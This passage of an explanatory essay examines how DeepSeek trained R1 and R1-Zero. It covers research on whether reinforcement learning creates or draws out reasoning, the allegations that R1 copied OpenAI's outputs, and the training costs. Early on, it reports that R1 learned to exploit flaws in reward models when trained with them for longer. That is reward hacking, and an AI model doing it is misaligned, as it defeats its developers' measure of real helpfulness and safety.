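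The first round of reinforcement learning added a reward for sticking to one language. DeepSeek then had the model answer a large set of questions several times and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, some of them from V3's training data. The second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used reward models, networks that score answers for helpfulness and safety, only in the last 400 steps, because R1 learned to exploit their flaws when trained with them for longer.

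DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples. The finished R1 therefore learned from selected answers by the model from the first round of reinforcement learning, but did not keep that model's parameters. Fine-tuning alone brought the AIME score to 78.1%, about the same as R1-Zero's, and the second round of reinforcement learning added less than two points. So R1 learned most of its mathematics by imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning.

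"RL-only" describes R1-Zero but not R1. DeepSeek is open about this and calls both kinds of training "indispensable". But the title of the Nature paper names R1, while the claim about pure reinforcement learning rests on R1-Zero. R1-Zero did better than R1 on six of DeepSeek's 21 measures, with the widest gaps on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%) and graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%). This somewhat supports DeepSeek's hypothesis that human ways of reasoning can hold a model back, although the two models differ in many other respects.

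### Does the training create reasoning or draw it out?

V3's base model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems, so reinforcement learning may only have made it do more reliably what it could do before. Yue and colleagues tested this idea on other models with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Take a problem that a model gets right 2% of the time. It will probably fail on any one try, but its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is

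1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

Training that raised a model's accuracy on a problem from 2% to 50% would greatly improve pass@1 but barely change pass@256. A rise in pass@256 would suggest that the model had learned to solve something new.

Yue and colleagues mostly found no such rise. After 450 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on held-out competition problems had gone from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

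Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model had solved AIME problems by luck, since the answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and a model with hundreds of tries might guess some of them. They read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

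By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained on its answers) beat its base model at every k, which suggests it had learned something new from R1. DeepSeek's own results are consistent with this. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's examples.

The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion, and their training runs were far shorter than DeepSeek's. They leave open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model. Model size does seem to matter, since DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no progress on AIME.

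The choice of problems may matter even more. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. The base model learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that size, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on much harder problems did not help, presumably because the model almost never earned a reward. On this account, both camps are right, and the earlier tests found nothing new because they used school and competition mathematics, which base models have seen a lot of. The evidence comes from very small models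 and one artificial kind of problem, but no study of a commercial model could control its training data so closely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also makes a case for new abilities, arguing that reinforcement learning improves small skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. Some invented numbers show how this could work. If a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 44,000 tries. At 95% per step, it will succeed about once in five:

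0.70³⁰ ≈ 0.00002

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

A problem that went unsolved in 256 tries can now be solved, even though no single step is new. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on what we mean by "new ability".

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of how little has to change, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which scored 10.0% on 120 AIME problems, with a version trained with GRPO, which scored 19.3%. Then they let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. Substituting about 4% of tokens in this way raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised the score to 13.2% and recovered 35% of the gain.

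Only a few tokens were borrowed from the model trained with reinforcement learning, but they changed everything that followed. The answers became almost twice as long as the base model's. Using the base model's top-ranked token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%, so the trained model was supplying choices that the base model would not have made. Evidently the base model could already carry out most of the steps but could not reliably select the right ones.

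DeepSeek's position is closer to its critics' than its language about self-evolution suggests. Guo and colleagues begin with the hypothesis that unrestricted training encourages "the emergence of new reasoning capabilities", but conclude that base models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning and that reinforcement learning unlocks it. In the expanded paper, DeepSeek adds that V3's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code (and on some text from other AI models), so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. As far as these studies show, nobody has published a test like Yue and colleagues' on R1-Zero itself. On the present evidence, reinforcement learning mostly drew out and organized reasoning skills the base model already had, and may have extended them on problems at the edge of its ability.

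### What was new

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and showed that reinforcement learning could produce a model that reasons at length. It did not publish the method. DeepSeek therefore had the considerable advantage of knowing that the goal was reachable, but it had to work out how to get there. It describes two failed attempts in the expanded R1 paper. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or to judge whether it was correct. The other borrowed tree search from the Go program AlphaGo, but the search became unmanageable because text can continue in far more ways than a board game. These experiments suggest that DeepSeek did not have OpenAI's method.

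Other parts of R1's method were already public. *STaR*, from 2022, trained a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. *Tülu 3*, an open project that Lambert and colleagues described in November 2024, used automatic checks of correctness as rewards. Kimi k1.5, another Chinese model, appeared in the same month as R1 and also relied on large-scale reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it alongside o1 and R1 as an example of the new approach.

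That leaves R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Yue and colleagues, who also criticize the method, call this "zero" setting a significant innovation. They credit R1 with being the first model with downloadable parameters to match or surpass o1. DeepSeek had found that a simple method was enough and published it, and other researchers quickly adopted it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applies it to a range of open base models, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues were still using GRPO in October 2026.

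The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, praises R1 but rates the achievement lower than DeepSeek's admirers do. In CSET's *Mu-ming Poo*, a translated interview with the Chinese newspaper Liberation Daily, he says that R1 is not an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1" but development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed, and that the second kind may have the greater impact. His examples of true breakthroughs are the transformer and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's parameters. By that standard, o1 and nearly everything else in the field since 2017 would also fall short. His judgement is fair to R1, which combined known methods to match an existing model. It is a little harsh on R1-Zero, because training it answered a question that o1 had left open, namely whether a model needs to see examples of good reasoning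 before it can improve by trial and error.

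## What the Nature paper says about distillation and training cost

If R1-Zero had been trained on OpenAI's examples, it would not show that a model can learn to reason without examples. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Quanta Magazine reported that some sources named o1 in particular.

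DeepSeek gave its fullest answer when Nature published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper and is an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, called this "a very welcome precedent". In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model and added details about safety and the kinds of data it had used. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes the view that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". DeepSeek disclosed a good deal, but not the full training data.

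"Trained on OpenAI's outputs" can mean that the base model picked up ChatGPT's answers from the web, that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on reasoning written by o1, or that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to write ordinary chat examples. Only the second would undermine the claim that R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's text in the base model

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the expanded paper, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text that a developer has a model write for training). But it admits that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it "did not intentionally include" such text in the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training, for which developers often save their best data.

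The word "intentionally" is reasonable. V3's training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens, and nobody could have collected that much text in 2024 without including some of ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek could have tried to remove them. It deleted about six million texts in mathematics alone to keep test questions out of the data, but it describes no similar filter for AI-written answers. Such a filter would have been harder to build because AI-written answers, unlike test questions, have no known wording to search for.

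If reinforcement learning mostly draws out skills that the base model already has, it matters where the base model got them. OpenAI could have contributed to R1 without DeepSeek copying anything on purpose, through web pages in V3's training data that contained answers from OpenAI's models. Two facts suggest that this added little to R1's reasoning. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3's data, and OpenAI did not release o1 until September, so the web pages should not have contained o1's answers. OpenAI's earlier models were also poor at this kind of problem. GPT-4o scored only 9.3% on the 2024 AIME, less than R1-Zero did at the very start of its training. ChatGPT's answers may have taught the base model some mathematics and a way of explaining it, but they are unlikely to have taught it a skill that ChatGPT lacked.

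### Where R1's examples came from

DeepSeek lists only questions for R1-Zero's training: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. If that description is accurate, R1-Zero's training could not have included o1's reasoning.

R1 did learn from examples, so its case depends on who wrote them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the sources for R1, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives them for V3, some of whose examples R1 reused:

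| Examples | Number | Who or what wrote them, according to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| R1's cold-start reasoning | Thousands | R1-Zero, with rewriting by people and V3 |
| R1's later reasoning examples | About 600,000 | The model from R1's first round of reinforcement learning |
| R1's other examples | About 200,000 | Partly reused from V3, with V3 adding reasoning to some |
| V3's reasoning examples | Part of 1.5 million | An early internal R1 and specialist models that learned from it |
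| V3's other examples | The rest of the 1.5 million | DeepSeek-V2.5, with people checking the answers |

The table lists no OpenAI models. The first row is not fully certain, because DeepSeek says at one point only that "an LLM" rewrote the cold-start examples. A few paragraphs later it names V3 as the model it used to refine them, so V3 probably did both jobs.

The ordinary chat examples in R1's fine-tuning data trace back to V2.5, an older DeepSeek model. If V2.5 had learned its conversational style from ChatGPT, R1 could have inherited some of it. That would explain R1's phrasing better than its success in mathematics competitions. These general questions account for 22% of the fine-tuning examples but, because they are short, only about 6% of the tokens.

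DeepSeek does not object to distillation and presents the transfer of R1's reasoning to V3 as one of V3's main contributions. In a test on V2.5, training on data from the R1 line raised accuracy on MATH problems from 74.6% to 83.2% and roughly doubled the length of the answers. DeepSeek therefore knew how well copying a reasoning model works, but it denies having copied OpenAI's.

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Read strictly, that statement does not rule out other kinds of examples or the use of other companies' models. The expanded R1 paper makes a broader claim, attributing nearly all the fine-tuning material to DeepSeek's own models and staff.

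DeepSeek did use OpenAI's models to test R1. It used GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers in two tests of general chat, and GPT-4o to judge whether answers were safe. For o1, DeepSeek copied the scores from OpenAI's reports, explaining that the model was difficult to access from mainland China. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek had not collected o1's answers in bulk. A company that had done so should have been able to get a few thousand more for a test, but it might also give the same explanation to hide what it had done.

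### Experiments without OpenAI's reasoning

DeepSeek also ran an experiment to show that its method does not depend on o1. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before any of o1's reasoning was on the web. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the same model scored 7.9% and 4.6%. The base model could not have memorized the 2025 problems, because they did not exist when Alibaba released it.

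This is good evidence that trial and error can improve mathematical reasoning without o1's outputs. It is less informative about R1. The model scored 22.3%, far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and DeepSeek doesn't report the model's score before reinforcement learning, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Alibaba had also specialized the model in mathematics, which may be why it improved when DeepSeek's early attempts with another 7-billion-parameter model failed. A model from August 2024 could still have been trained on many of GPT-4's answers.

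DeepSeek's sentence about the date of the experiment is ambiguous. The more natural reading is that only Alibaba's model was older than o1, since DeepSeek says it chose that model to avoid earlier exposure to reasoning examples. The sentence could also mean that the training itself took place before o1 came out, in which case DeepSeek was already trying this method before OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked.

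Replications by other groups, such as SimpleRL-Zoo, are further evidence. Tunstall told Scientific American that he could not be 100% sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples, but that the replications suggest its recipe was good enough without them. He thinks the evidence is now "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", though a publication can rarely prove that its authors did not do something.

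The replications have the same limit. They show that DeepSeek did not need o1's reasoning, which makes the accusation less plausible, but DeepSeek could have used it anyway. They also relied on other companies' base models, which were much smaller than R1 and whose training data outsiders cannot inspect either.

Publishing the complete training data would help more, because outsiders could at least search it for traces of OpenAI's models. In Nature, Guo and colleagues offer only samples of the fine-tuning data and of the questions for reinforcement learning. In the expanded R1 paper, they promise the data at a web address given as "xxx", evidently a placeholder, and mention that the reviewers received data as an attachment.

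They could also clear up a discrepancy in the numbers. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's training went through its questions 1.6 times, at 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. That implies

10,400 × 32 / 1.6 = 208,000

different questions, while the four kinds of reasoning question listed add up to about 80,000. Perhaps R1-Zero used a larger set than the one DeepSeek describes. The mismatch is no sign of distillation, but it shows how little a reader can check.

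The R1 study has drawn criticism despite peer review. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a critical review of the study in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, raises the question of how we should judge a large model that its makers publish as a scientific achievement. The review criticizes DeepSeek's account of its training data as opaque and says the work would be hard to reproduce. Both complaints are fair, although they apply more strongly to o1.

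R1's reasoning probably did not come from OpenAI. DeepSeek's account is detailed and mostly consistent, and others have found that the method works. The best evidence against that account would be OpenAI's records of who collected its models' answers and how many they took, which peer reviewers cannot access.

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distilling its models on a large scale. The accusation concerns a different company's models and came after both R1 and the Nature paper, so it cannot show that R1 learned from o1, but it does bear on DeepSeek's credibility. Much of the case for R1's independence rests on DeepSeek's description of its own data, which would be harder to accept if the company were proven to have secretly copied a competitor on another occasion.

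### What R1 and V3 cost

The Nature paper's supplement also gave the cost of training R1 for the first time. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the fine-tuning examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours:

512 × 198 = 101,376

512 × 80 = 40,960

101,376 + 40,960 + 5,000 = 147,336

DeepSeek rounds this to 147,000 GPU-hours and assumes an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives $294,000. It describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", but four days is 96 hours, and the extra 16 hours would add about $16,000.

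DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips, which it wrote as "64*8". Some reports give the number as 648 because the multiplication sign got lost. DeepSeek reports a total of 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, which matches 512 chips running for 198 hours. Running 648 chips for that long would have used about 128,000.

The $294,000 covers only the training that turned V3's base model into R1. Scientific American has a subheading that says DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000", but the article itself adds the roughly $6 million for the base model. The two sets of figures fit together like this:

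| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

R1's own training therefore made up about 5% of the total cost. The low training cost that alarmed investors in January 2025 was V3's, as DeepSeek had not yet published a figure for R1.

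The figure for V3 is plausible. At about 250 billion operations per token, the estimate by Zhao and colleagues, 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the time spent on pre-training gives the speed of each chip:

3.7 × 10²⁴ / (2,664,000 × 3,600) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

That is about 40% of an H800's peak 16-bit speed, and a smaller share of its peak 8-bit speed. A well-run cluster can reach this, so DeepSeek did not need a hidden stock of chips to train V3 in the time it reports.

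R1's low cost does not point to copying either. If DeepSeek's accounts are honest, R1-Zero took over two thirds of the GPU-hours that the company counts for R1. A company that already had a large collection of o1's reasoning could have skipped that stage and gone straight to fine-tuning, which is much cheaper.

### What the figures leave out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says its $5.576 million cost covers only the official training run, excluding earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. Those experiments included the paired training runs for expert balancing and FP8. V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training also look too few to include training the internal R1 model that generated V3's reasoning examples.

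R1's cost figure has similar omissions. The table of costs leaves out DeepSeek's first trials of the method, on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips. It also leaves out the failed attempts with smaller models, step-by-step rewards and tree search, and the run of more than 10,000 steps on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nor does it include the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table counts only GPU-hours, so it excludes salaries and the cost of having people rewrite and check examples.

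DeepSeek's $2 an hour is a notional rent. It is a sensible way to compare one training run with another, because it spreads the cost of a chip over all the work the chip does. It says little about how much money a company needs before it can begin. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and pre-training occupied it for less than two months. At the same $2, keeping that cluster busy for a whole year would cost

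2,048 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $36 million

or about six times the published total for V3 and R1. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published how much computing its research used, but a lab that tests its ideas as thoroughly as DeepSeek did must run its chips for far longer than the final training takes.

Buying the hardware costs even more. High-Flyer's second cluster of A100s cost roughly $140 million, about 24 times the $5.87 million. That figure excludes the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 and R1.

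None of this makes the published figures false. DeepSeek said what V3's figure excluded when it first published the number, but many people who repeated it left that out. Scientific American contrasts DeepSeek's $6 million with the tens of millions of dollars that competing models are thought to have cost. That comparison is fair if the larger sums also cover only the final training runs. If they include research, staff or hardware, DeepSeek's advantage is smaller than it looks.
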